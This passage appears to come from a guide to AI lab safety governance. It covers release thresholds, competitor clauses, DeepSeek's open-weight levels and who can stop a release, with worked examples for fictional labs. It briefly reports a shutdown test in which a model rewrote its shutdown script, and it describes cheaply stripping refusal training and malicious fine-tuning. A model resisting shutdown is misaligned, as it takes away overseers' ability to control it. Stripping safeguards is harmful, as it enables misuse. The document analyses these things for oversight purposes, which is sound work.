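Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required a model either to be far enough below the thresholds or to have the required safeguards. If neither was true, Anthropic had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. The 2026 rewrite dropped an earlier pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also moves many goals into a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments.

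An aim can be demanding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to find ways past its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The goal had a deadline of January 1, 2027, a stated "moderate confidence" of success, and a test of whether Anthropic had met it. Anthropic reported meeting it on October 6, 2026. Anthropic could not have honestly promised that result in February, because it depended on research that might have failed.

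An aim is weak because a lab can miss it and still proceed. A lab can reasonably make firm commitments about its own actions, such as running a test or delaying a release, and state aims for results that depend on a discovery. If the discovery is essential to safety, the lab should firmly commit to waiting for it.

#### When competitors lack safeguards

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

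The argument for such a clause is that a criminal who can get help from an unprotected model won't bother with a protected one, so the protected model's filters annoy customers and stop few attacks. This is plausible for a single, widely available capability, but less so when the protected model is better, easier to use or cheaper. And if every lab has such a clause, they can all loosen their safeguards by citing one another.

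Anthropic's version works in the opposite direction, adding duties when the company knows enough about its rivals. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

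The two clauses differ when a lab doesn't know what a rival has done. OpenAI's requirements stay in place, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay doesn't arise, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. Anthropic adds that it may pause in other circumstances too, but it could have done so anyway.

Google DeepMind makes a milder point about security. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges that security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

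A competitor clause can relax only the duties a lab set for itself. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has no exception for a lab whose rivals are careless, so the legal head should state in the clause that legal duties continue whatever competitors do.

### A risk threshold in numbers

Suppose Heron's lab replaces its qualitative red line with a numerical one. The lab will not release a model that adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a region. All the figures here are invented.

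The lab first estimates the chance of such an attack in a year without Heron, say 0.5%. It estimates that Heron without safeguards would triple this to 1.5%, an increase of 1 percentage point, which is five times the limit. It then estimates that its safeguards would cut the increase by 90%, to 0.1 points, which is half the limit. An attack would do $4 billion of damage, so the safeguards would reduce the expected added damage from $40 million a year to $4 million.

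| | Best guess | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an attack without Heron | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Multiplier from Heron without safeguards | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Share of the added risk that safeguards remove | 90% | 97% | 70% |
| Damage per attack | $4 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Added chance before safeguards (points) | 1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Added chance after safeguards (points) | 0.1 | 0.0015 | 3 |
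| Expected added damage before safeguards, per year | $40 million | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected added damage after safeguards, per year | $4 million | $15,000 | $300 million |

The pessimistic result after safeguards is 2,000 times the optimistic one. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but any one of the following errors would put Heron over the limit on its own. Heron adds 0.4 percentage points if the starting chance is 2%, 0.25 if the multiplier is 6, and 0.3 if the safeguards are only 70% effective.

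The best guess also understates the risk. If the lab gives the pessimistic column a one-in-ten chance of being right, that column alone adds 0.3 points to the average, which is already too much. So the lab shouldn't release Heron on these figures, even though its best guess is half the limit. It would do best to work on the safeguards, the only one of the first three inputs it can both improve and test directly.

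Labs seldom publish figures like those in the table, perhaps because critics could fairly say that the lab had made them up. Anthropic met a simpler version of this problem in 2024, when it dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its models and the next threshold because evaluation science wasn't mature enough to support a precise one. Publishing a failure rate for the safeguards might also encourage attackers. And in a lawsuit after a real blackout, the lab's own estimate of the chance of one would be key evidence against it.

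The legal risk is a poor reason to skip the calculation. A lab that skipped it would still have known about the danger, and would have a worse record of considering it. Even a very rough estimate shows decision-makers which assumption they are relying on.

### What the lawyer adds to the text

The legal head turns the threshold into a clause that staff can follow. For Heron's lab, it might look like this:

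> A model reaches the cyber threshold when it solves at least half of the eight-hour challenges in our current test set, after our testers have trained it to stop refusing and given it the best tools they have. The head of safety decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and may decide that it has before testing is complete. From then on, only the evaluation team may use the model until the head of security confirms in writing that every control in Annex B is working. The chief executive may grant one exception per model, for up to 14 days, and must send the reasons to the board the same day.

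**Defined terms.** Without the wording on tools and refusals, the lab could report Heron's 41% and carry on. Definitions also have to be consistent with each other. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it meets the threshold for automated research, and the company's duties to delay when it leads and to get an outside review both depend on this term. But one way to meet the threshold is about the pace of progress, not any particular model. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met in that way, while the system card for its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, says the model itself doesn't appear to meet it. It's therefore unclear whether Anthropic has a highly capable model in the policy's sense, a question a lawyer could have raised before publication.

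The clause assigns the decision to a named position, so someone is always responsible for making it. In its November post, OpenAI writes that its safety group "may" review determinations, so it is unclear when the group must do so.

As in the first-year plan for Heron's lab, every promise needs a record that would show whether the lab kept it. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is easy to check, since anyone can compare the dates. Its promise to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard is nearly impossible to break, because almost any effort could be called significant.

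**A procedure for exceptions.** Anthropic's log of its policy's history (2026) includes a 2024 admission that the company had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The extra time had allowed better testing, and Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months. A clause for late tests, like the one suggested for Heron's evaluations, would have covered the delay without doubling the interval for every later model. Heron's clause is deliberately awkward to use. The chief executive has to explain an exception to the board the same day, and so will probably ask for one only when it matters.

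## Deciding whether to publish model weights

A lab can correct most release decisions later, but it can't recall weights once it has published them. Before publishing, it therefore has to consider everything people might do with the model for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including with tools that don't exist yet.

The lab also gives up every safeguard that runs on its own servers. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but it is easy to remove. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 and kept its general abilities. A licence adds little protection. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model, and a criminal would ignore a stricter one.

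Tests of a hosted model are a poor guide to the risk of the downloaded version, which can run without the provider's guardrails. In Concordia AI's shutdown test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script more than three times as often without those guardrails as with them.

Withholding weights also has disadvantages. Companies can run a downloaded model on confidential data without sending that data to anyone, and researchers can examine the model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek also sees defensive benefits, since security teams can run open models locally and outside developers can build safety tools on them. A lab that refused to publish whenever it had a doubt would give up all of these benefits.

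### DeepSeek's three levels

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that open source was an unshakable principle and that even the most powerful models would be open. This account comes from Russian retellings collected in Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026), so his exact words are uncertain. The 12-page policy summary DeepSeek published in December makes that promise conditional. DeepSeek now has a procedure for withholding a model, though it still supports open weights and has not announced the closure of any particular model.

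The policy covers risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities" (高影响力双重用途能力), DeepSeek's term for abilities that can be used for good or harm. Its four risk areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception.

DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It then compares the model in each area with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models accessible through an API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that an overall ranking wouldn't be enough, because a model can trail the leaders on broad tests and still be worryingly good at one task.

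The comparison puts the model at level L1, L2 or L3 in each area. The table combines the accounts of IT之家, 刘 and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*.

| Level | Comparison | Online service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, explicit approval | The same, plus tests without service safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
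| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis | Withheld unless the red-line analysis confirms a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

A red-line analysis compares the residual risk with the outcomes DeepSeek has said it won't accept. For an L3 model, the default is to withhold the weights, and the people who want to publish them have to show that there is a margin between the residual risk and the red lines. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

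DeepSeek approves the online service and the weights separately. It writes in its policy that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and on what conditions. This framing is sensible because it gives the lab an alternative to cancelling a model that was expensive to train. It also means that the same decision can serve both safety and profit. The business magazine Inc. Russia notes that closing the strongest models could make corporate customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service. If DeepSeek withholds an L3 model, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it did so because of the red-line analysis or the sales forecast.

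### Egret 2 goes through the procedure

The fictional Hangzhou lab that built Egret adopts DeepSeek's rules for its next model, Egret 2. All the scores are invented, and higher scores mean more dangerous abilities.

| Risk area | Egret 2 | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 55% | 62% | 78% | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 34% | 30% | 45% | L2 |
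| Cyberattacks | 67% | 48% | 66% | L3 |
| Loss of control | 12% | 20% | 35% | L1 |

The cyber test has 200 challenges. Egret 2 solved 134 and the leading closed model solved 132, a difference far too small to show which is better. The lab still has to treat Egret 2 as L3, because matching the closed model is enough for that level. If Egret 2 had solved three fewer, it would have been L2 and the presumption against publishing its weights would not have applied. A careful lab would set a margin around each boundary and assign any model within it to the higher level.

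The lab carries out a red-line analysis of Egret 2's online service with the safeguards switched on. One of its red lines is a model that lets someone with no hacking experience shut down a hospital's network. Ten volunteers try this on a replica, and none gets far, because the filters block most of their requests. The lab adds identity checks for the advanced cyber features and approves the service. Because Egret 2 is a public chatbot in China, it also has to complete the filing procedure before it opens.

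L3 in any one area triggers the strictest rule, so the low score for chemical and biological risk doesn't exempt Egret 2. The lab turns off the filters and tests all four areas again. This time none of the volunteers shuts down the hospital, but four of the ten gain administrator access, which the lab's experts consider one step short of a shutdown. Egret 2 hasn't crossed the red line, but the experts conclude that the margin is too thin because a slightly better hacking tool could supply the missing step. The ethics committee refuses to publish the weights.

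The engineers then remove much of the cyber capability, and the new version solves 88 challenges (44%). That would be L1, but to check whether the change will last, the testers spend a week training the model on public hacking exercises, and its score recovers to 54%. The same training takes the strongest open model from 48% to 50%, so the reduced version is L2. It is also still L2 in manipulation. The lab publishes it after another red-line analysis, tests without filters and approval by the committee. The public can use the full Egret 2 online and download the weaker version.

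The lab had to fill several gaps in the reported rules to get this far.

IT之家 lists testing without service safeguards as a step for L2 models, while 刘 reports that DeepSeek requires it for every model it intends to publish. The second reading is safer and fits the purpose of the tests, since an L1 model also loses its service filters when its weights are published. It is also unclear whether an L3 model must meet all the L2 conditions as well as its own. The lab should assume that it must, because it would be odd if a more dangerous model could skip the mitigations.

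The ethics committee must approve the release of weights for L2 and L3 models. The reports don't identify who gives the "explicit approval" for an online service, which matters because the service is the only way most people would access an L3 model.

Accounts also differ on the margin required below the red line. IT之家 and 刘 describe it as "sufficient" (充分), but 凤凰网科技 reports only that a margin must exist and be on record. Under the weaker wording, a model barely below the red line would qualify. Neither version specifies how large the margin must be.

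Releasing a model in stages gives a lab time to learn something before the final stage, but the lab can't undo a stage it has already completed. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse in between. A lab could also begin with a hosted service, or give the weights to selected researchers before everyone else, though the weights may leak. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later.

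### The argument from added risk

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other labs have released, on the reasoning that publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this idea more precise. It proposed that anyone assessing open weights should identify the threat, establish what risk and defences exist without open models, find evidence of the risk the model adds, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. It found that most studies of misuse had skipped at least one of these steps, so they couldn't show how much risk open models added.

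Comparing a model with what is already publicly available is useful because a model that repeats a chemistry textbook may look alarming in a test while giving a poisoner nothing new. The comparison also puts the most scrutiny on models whose effects the lab knows least about. If Egret 2 is better at hacking than any model previously released for download, nobody has seen what criminals do with a model that capable.

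The comparison changes whenever a rival publishes a stronger model. Egret 2's lab could keep the original weights in storage and recheck their cyber level as the field advances.

| Date | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Egret 2 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 48% | 66% | 67% | L3 |
| October 2027 | 60% | 75% | 67% | L2 |
| June 2028 | 70% | 84% | 67% | L1 |

In eighteen months, the cyber rules for the same weights go from a presumption against release to standard procedures, even though four in ten untrained people can still use them to get administrator access to a hospital's systems. A defender of relative levels would answer that withholding Egret 2 protects nobody, because by June 2028 the hospital will face a model that lets 70% of untrained people do this anyway.

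That answer is mostly right about Egret 2, but it doesn't explain why anyone should have published the 70% model. Its developer could have justified publication by pointing to a 68% model, and nobody ever decides whether the total risk is acceptable. The baseline for comparison can't be lowered later either, because copies of published models stay in circulation.

The argument also assumes, as OpenAI's competitor clause does, that criminals can easily switch models. Egret 2 might add risk despite its lower score if it runs on a single cheap server while the 70% model needs a rack of them. A lab that relies on a rival's model to justify publishing its own should check that an ordinary criminal can use the rival's model.

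#### Do the red lines solve this?

DeepSeek's best reply is that the levels only determine how much scrutiny a model gets, while the red lines set a fixed limit. A rival can move a model from L3 to L2 without making a blackout or a nerve agent any more acceptable. An L2 model still needs a red-line analysis before release, so DeepSeek shouldn't move the bar past a red line itself.

The fixed limit stops applying once a less careful lab has broken it. Suppose the 70% model of June 2028 does let untrained people shut down hospitals, and Egret's lab has a new model at 69% that does the same. Under the reported rules, the new model is L1, so no red-line analysis is required. The standard assessment might catch the problem, but the reports don't describe that assessment.

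The red lines may also be less fixed than their name suggests. According to the Bulgarian report on the policy, DeepSeek writes that they rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on "emerging international discussion" (translated). Even if the wording of a red line stays the same, experts may judge a model at 69% more leniently once an open model at 70% has been available for a year.

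Expert judgement can be appropriate. The risk estimates for Heron varied by a factor of 2,000, so a precise limit would have made them seem more rigorous than they were. But someone needs to check that judgement, and DeepSeek keeps the records of its safety margins internally. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the model card for each future release will state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish. DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing the full margin analysis for its most capable models, so if it releases an L3 model, readers will learn that the experts were satisfied but may not learn what nearly changed their minds.

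Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how Egret 2 almost broke into a hospital would help an attacker succeed. It is much harder to see why a lab would need to hide the wording of a red line, the number of experts who judged the margin, or whether any of them disagreed.

Relative levels also need a rule about which models to compare with, and when. If a rival published a strong open model the night before Egret 2's approval meeting, Egret 2's cyber level could drop. OpenAI and others reserve their closed models' full cyber capabilities for vetted users, so a tester with an ordinary API account would see a model that refuses much of the work and would underestimate it. That would make the rule stricter, since Egret 2 would reach L3 sooner. A lab in a hurry to publish could loosen the rule by using the closed lab's published scores for the unrestricted model instead.

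### How other developers test open weights

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff went further than removing filters and tried to make the larger model dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the staff trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking competitions.

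The retrained model still did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. It scored slightly higher than existing open models in biology but didn't substantially advance what people could already download. OpenAI could therefore justify the release both by the model's own level of risk and by how little it added to existing open models. The result applies only to a model from 2025, but the method tests open weights better than DeepSeek's reported method, which removes only the safeguards around the model. OpenAI also attacked the safeguards inside it. *BadLlama* showed that an attacker can remove those for the price of a cheap phone. Malicious fine-tuning takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, so a small lab might reserve the full test for models at L2 and above.

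Benchmarks also don't show whether a model helps real people. In 2024, Meta had 62 employees attempt hacking challenges with and without Llama 3. In another study, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and some with Llama 3 as well. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either study. Such trials measure the danger much more directly than benchmark scores do, but they are slow and expensive, and a null result from a small group can't rule out a modest effect.

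Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) builds a comparison with rivals into its red line. Meta defined its highest risk level, Critical, as a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and committed to stop developing such a model. At the next level down, High, it would not release the model. The word "uniquely" makes the Critical threshold depend on what else is available, so if a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's might not count as Critical. DeepSeek's structure is better on this point because the comparison comes before the red line and, at least on paper, is not part of how the red line is defined.

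The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI relies more on fixed limits. In its first version, published in July 2025, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks intolerable risk. A model below both can follow routine procedures, one between them needs stronger mitigations and a controlled release, and one above the red line has to stop. A rival's release doesn't change a model's zone. No model crossed a red line in the accompanying tests, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of this framework, so it combines relative levels with someone else's list of absolute dangers.

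The Bulgarian report says that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have weakened the offensive cyber capabilities of advanced models before releasing them. This is a more promising safeguard for open weights than a filter, because it is part of every copy of the model. How long it lasts depends on the developer's method. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training, with no measurable loss of other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Offensive cyber skills are probably harder to remove than biological knowledge, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

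ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, had an Alignment and Preparedness team by October 2026. The name suggests work similar to OpenAI's, but it doesn't show whether the team can stop a release. Publishing weights is also a less pressing question for ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed. Liang complained to investors in July about ByteDance keeping them closed, asking what good it did.

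### A rule for Heron's lab

Heron's lab could keep DeepSeek's separate approvals and presumption against release, and close the main gaps with a clause like this:

We choose the comparison models on the day the full evaluation starts and do not replace them if a competitor releases a stronger one. We do a red-line analysis for every model whose weights we plan to publish, whatever its level. The analysis uses the highest scores our testers obtain after removing all service safeguards and training the model to stop refusing. A competitor's release is never a reason to accept a risk beyond a red line.

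The last sentence will sometimes stop the lab from releasing a model that would have done almost no extra harm, because the dangerous capability was already available elsewhere. A lab might reasonably find this unacceptable, but it should decide that before it has a finished model and can cite a competitor's release to justify its own.

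## Giving people and committees authority to decide

A framework that forbids a release has little effect unless it also names someone who can stop it. The lab has to settle who recommends a decision, who makes it and who can overrule it. It also has to settle what happens to the model while the decision is pending, because a committee has much less to decide if customers are already using it.

### The three lines model

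Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. The teams that create a risk manage it day to day, a separate group challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes that AI companies adopt the model, arguing that it could expose risks that nobody covers and help the board oversee management.

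At Heron's lab, the researchers who train the model and the product team that sells it are responsible for its risks because they can change it. The evaluators, compliance staff and legal head challenge them. When the training team reports a reassuring first cyber score for Heron, the evaluators ask how the model would score with better tools. Months later, an internal auditor checks whether the evaluators ask this about every model or only about the ones that already worry them.

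Safety researchers don't fit fully into the model, because someone who builds Heron's filters is helping to make the product and shouldn't also decide whether the filters are good enough. A small lab may not be able to afford two teams, but it can require a different person to sign off. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, DeepSeek has mandated strict organisational independence between the teams that evaluate safety and the teams that manage releases. This should protect evaluators from product managers' deadline pressure, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from testing safeguards they built themselves.

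*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) traces the model to two papers by the Institute of Internal Auditors, from 2013 and 2020. The 2020 version lets a company combine the work of owning and challenging a risk, which is convenient for a lab with 300 people, but internal audit has to stay independent of management. METR's sample framework has much the same arrangement with the board added, dividing responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. Signatories of the EU code have to divide responsibility in a similar way.

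In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett acknowledges that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. The need for expertise is probably the hardest problem for an AI lab, because few auditors could judge the quality of an evaluation, even if many could confirm that it took place.

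The three lines model has a mixed record in banking, as banks that used it still got into serious trouble in the 2008 financial crisis. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) proposed adding external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line for financial institutions. The model is a sensible way to find gaps in an organisation chart, but there is little evidence of how much it reduces risk, especially at AI labs.

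### Who decides at four labs

The arrangements below come from OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and its agreements with two states that October, Anthropic's policies of May 2025 and July 2026, Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, and press accounts of DeepSeek's policy. Labs reorganise often, so the legal head should check the current versions before copying any of these arrangements.

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What outsiders can check |
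|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board; its safety committee can halt a release | The formal powers and what system cards disclose, but not minutes or votes |
| Anthropic | Teams that assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust has influence through the directors it elects | Published risk reports and some outside reviews |
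| Google DeepMind | Teams that prepare the response plan | One or more of three internal councils | Not specified | The councils' names and general roles, and published model reports |
| DeepSeek | Evaluation teams, presumably | Ethics committee for L2 and L3 weights; not reported for online services | Not reported | A statement in each future model card |

#### OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. It reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and can accept or reject its recommendations. The group's power therefore depends heavily on whether the chief executive listens to it. The framework doesn't name the members, so an outsider can't tell whether a lawyer is among them.

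The board's Safety and Security Committee has stronger formal powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general issued a conditional statement of no objection, and California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

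The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but is only an observer on the company's. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, didn't also serve on the company's board. Most of the nonprofit's directors, who oversee the company, could therefore still be directors of the company too.

These commitments are harder to drop quietly than a sentence in a voluntary policy. OpenAI has to give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and an attorney general can ask questions that a journalist can't. But the public might not know if the committee had threatened to halt a release and then backed down.

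#### Anthropic

Anthropic gives much of the work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the May 2025 policy, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in unclear cases, receives reports of possible breaches and tells the board about the serious ones. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a model has the safeguards it needs. This implies that either can block a release, although the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

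Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024. He understands the models far better than an outside compliance officer would, and he is senior enough to refuse the chief executive. But he also helps build the models he has to judge, and he benefits from the company's success.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and who gained the power to elect a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. The trustees have a narrow direct role, such as approving, with the board, risk reports that rely heavily on a comparison with rivals. They don't approve ordinary releases. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust is a much weaker check on investors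 who agree with each other than on management.

#### Google DeepMind

The February 2025 framework names three bodies that could approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The framework introduces them with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so a reader can't tell whether a particular model needs one approval or three, or whether some other body could give it. The AGI Safety Council also reviews how the company carries out the framework.

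A large company has reasons to be flexible about which council reviews a model, since a coding model and a consumer chatbot may need different reviewers. It could still publish a rule for choosing the council. Without one, a team might look for the council most likely to agree.

#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to 刘, they come from the management, 安全, legal, policy, models, product and operations teams, and outside experts join when necessary. Yicai Global translates 安全 as "security", but the word can equally mean "safety", so it's unclear whether the committee includes people who study dangerous model behaviour, people who protect the servers, or both.

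The committee both oversees and implements the risk policy, two roles that the three lines model would separate. A committee that approved a release on weak evidence would later review its own decision. Neither article reports how members vote, who appoints them, or whether the chief executive can overrule them.

Labs sometimes stop or delay work. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to have more time for safeguards, and also mentions OpenAI's pause in training. 刘 doesn't identify who made either decision. A chief executive could have made either one alone, so the delays don't show whether these committees and officers have any effect.

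### China's rules for ethics committees

The 2023 ethics review rules require organisations whose AI research touches sensitive ethical areas to have a committee. The reported membership of DeepSeek's committee differs from what the rules require.

| | 2023 rules | DeepSeek's committee, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least seven | At least seven |
| Leadership | One chair and several vice-chairs | One chair and two vice-chairs |
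| Expertise | Technical experts, plus experts in fields such as ethics and law | Seven company teams, including legal; no ethicist mentioned |
| Outsiders | At least one member from outside the organisation | Outside experts invited when necessary |
| Diversity | Members of different genders | Not reported |
| Independence | The organisation must protect independent review, and members must follow rules on conflicts of interest | Evaluation teams separate from release teams |
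| Voting | At least five members present, and two-thirds of those present in favour | Not reported |

The most important difference is whether the outsider is a member, because the committee can leave a non-member out of an awkward meeting. If DeepSeek intends this committee to satisfy the 2023 rules, it needs an outside member. The press accounts don't mention one, but the full internal policy may well provide for one.

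The voting rule can determine whether a release is approved. Suppose the committee has one member from each of the seven teams. Management, models, product and operations probably have the most to gain from a launch, and would win a simple majority by four votes to three. A two-thirds rule requires five votes out of seven, so legal, policy and safety could block the release together. If only five members attended, four votes would be enough to approve it, and two objectors could block it. A lab could therefore change the result by choosing when to meet, which is a good reason to require the safety and legal members to attend.

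China has since added measures specifically for AI. Ten government departments adopted them on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and issued them on April 3, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* explains that the August 2025 draft, which the final measures replace, let organisations set up a committee or outsource the review. The final version also lets a lab use an outside service centre, which will mostly help small companies.

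Reviewers have to consider human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). These criteria are broad enough to cover loss of control, but they include no score at which a committee should refuse approval.

The projects that need a second review by outside experts include models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, which could easily describe a general-purpose chatbot. The lab's committee reviews the project first, and a private company then applies to the local authorities, who assemble a group of experts. The experts have 30 days to respond. The committee bases its final decision on their opinion and generally reviews the project again at least every six months.

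This gives outsiders more influence over a Chinese lab's committee than any outsider has over OpenAI's advisory group. It isn't clear how often the requirement will apply to frontier models, because the 2023 rules waive the second review where an existing approval procedure covers ethics, and a lab might argue that the filing procedure for chatbots does. The measures are also aimed at research and development, so they don't necessarily require a new review when a lab publishes weights. DeepSeek may therefore go further than the law requires by having its committee approve weights.

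Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that a trial of the new ethics review system would begin in provinces with national AI pilot zones. Hangzhou has one, so DeepSeek's legal head should find out what the Zhejiang authorities expect.

### Choosing who can stop a release

#### A legal vote or legal advice

Giving the legal head a vote ensures that they are invited to the meeting. But if they believe a release would break the law and the committee outvotes them six to one, the vote doesn't change whether the release is lawful. Votes suit questions of judgement, such as whether a safety margin is wide enough, and the legal head has no special expertise in those.

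A lawyer who votes for a release may also have to defend it later, and will find it harder to advise the board neutrally. In the United States, a court may also treat the lawyer's contribution as a business decision, which legal privilege doesn't protect.

The legal head should usually give written advice without voting, and the committee should not be able to proceed without that advice. If the legal head concludes that a release would breach a law or the framework, the release should wait until the lab removes the conflict or the board hears the legal head in person.

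Putting legal advice in writing also makes it harder to misquote. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the chief technology officer that the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip a joint safety review with Microsoft. She asked the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression. This is one journalist's account of a private exchange, but any company could have the same misunderstanding, and a one-page memo would settle it.

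#### One officer or a committee

A single officer can act quickly at any hour and can't blame anyone else for the decision. But the chief executive can influence the decision by persuading, promoting or replacing that one person. A committee is harder to pressure, and its members know more between them. It is also slower, and each member may assume that someone else has read the full report.

The lab could let a single officer delay a release but require a committee to approve it, because an unnecessary delay might cost a few days' revenue, while a bad release of weights can't be undone. The officer could reasonably approve minor updates to a hosted service too, since the lab can switch the service off.

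#### A veto or an appeal to the board

A final veto is the strongest protection against commercial pressure, but if the person who holds it is wrong about a very expensive model, nobody can correct them. People may also hesitate to use a veto that strong, and a chief executive will be tempted to appoint someone who won't use it.

An appeal to the board brings in people who can overrule the chief executive. But directors usually know less about the model than the people arguing in front of them, and they may have to decide within a day. The appeal is also useless if the launch goes ahead before they decide.

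A temporary hold lets the safety lead stop a release but leaves the decision to the board's safety committee. The chief executive can't lift the hold, and the committee has to decide within, say, seven days. If it doesn't meet by then, the hold should continue. Otherwise, anyone who wanted the release could get it by delaying the meeting.

Formal authority doesn't guarantee that a decision will hold. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That dispute was about more than safety, but a board planning to stop a popular release should expect similar pressure. It will be able to resist more easily if it agreed on the rule for stopping a release months earlier and staff know the rule.

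### A disputed release at Heron's lab

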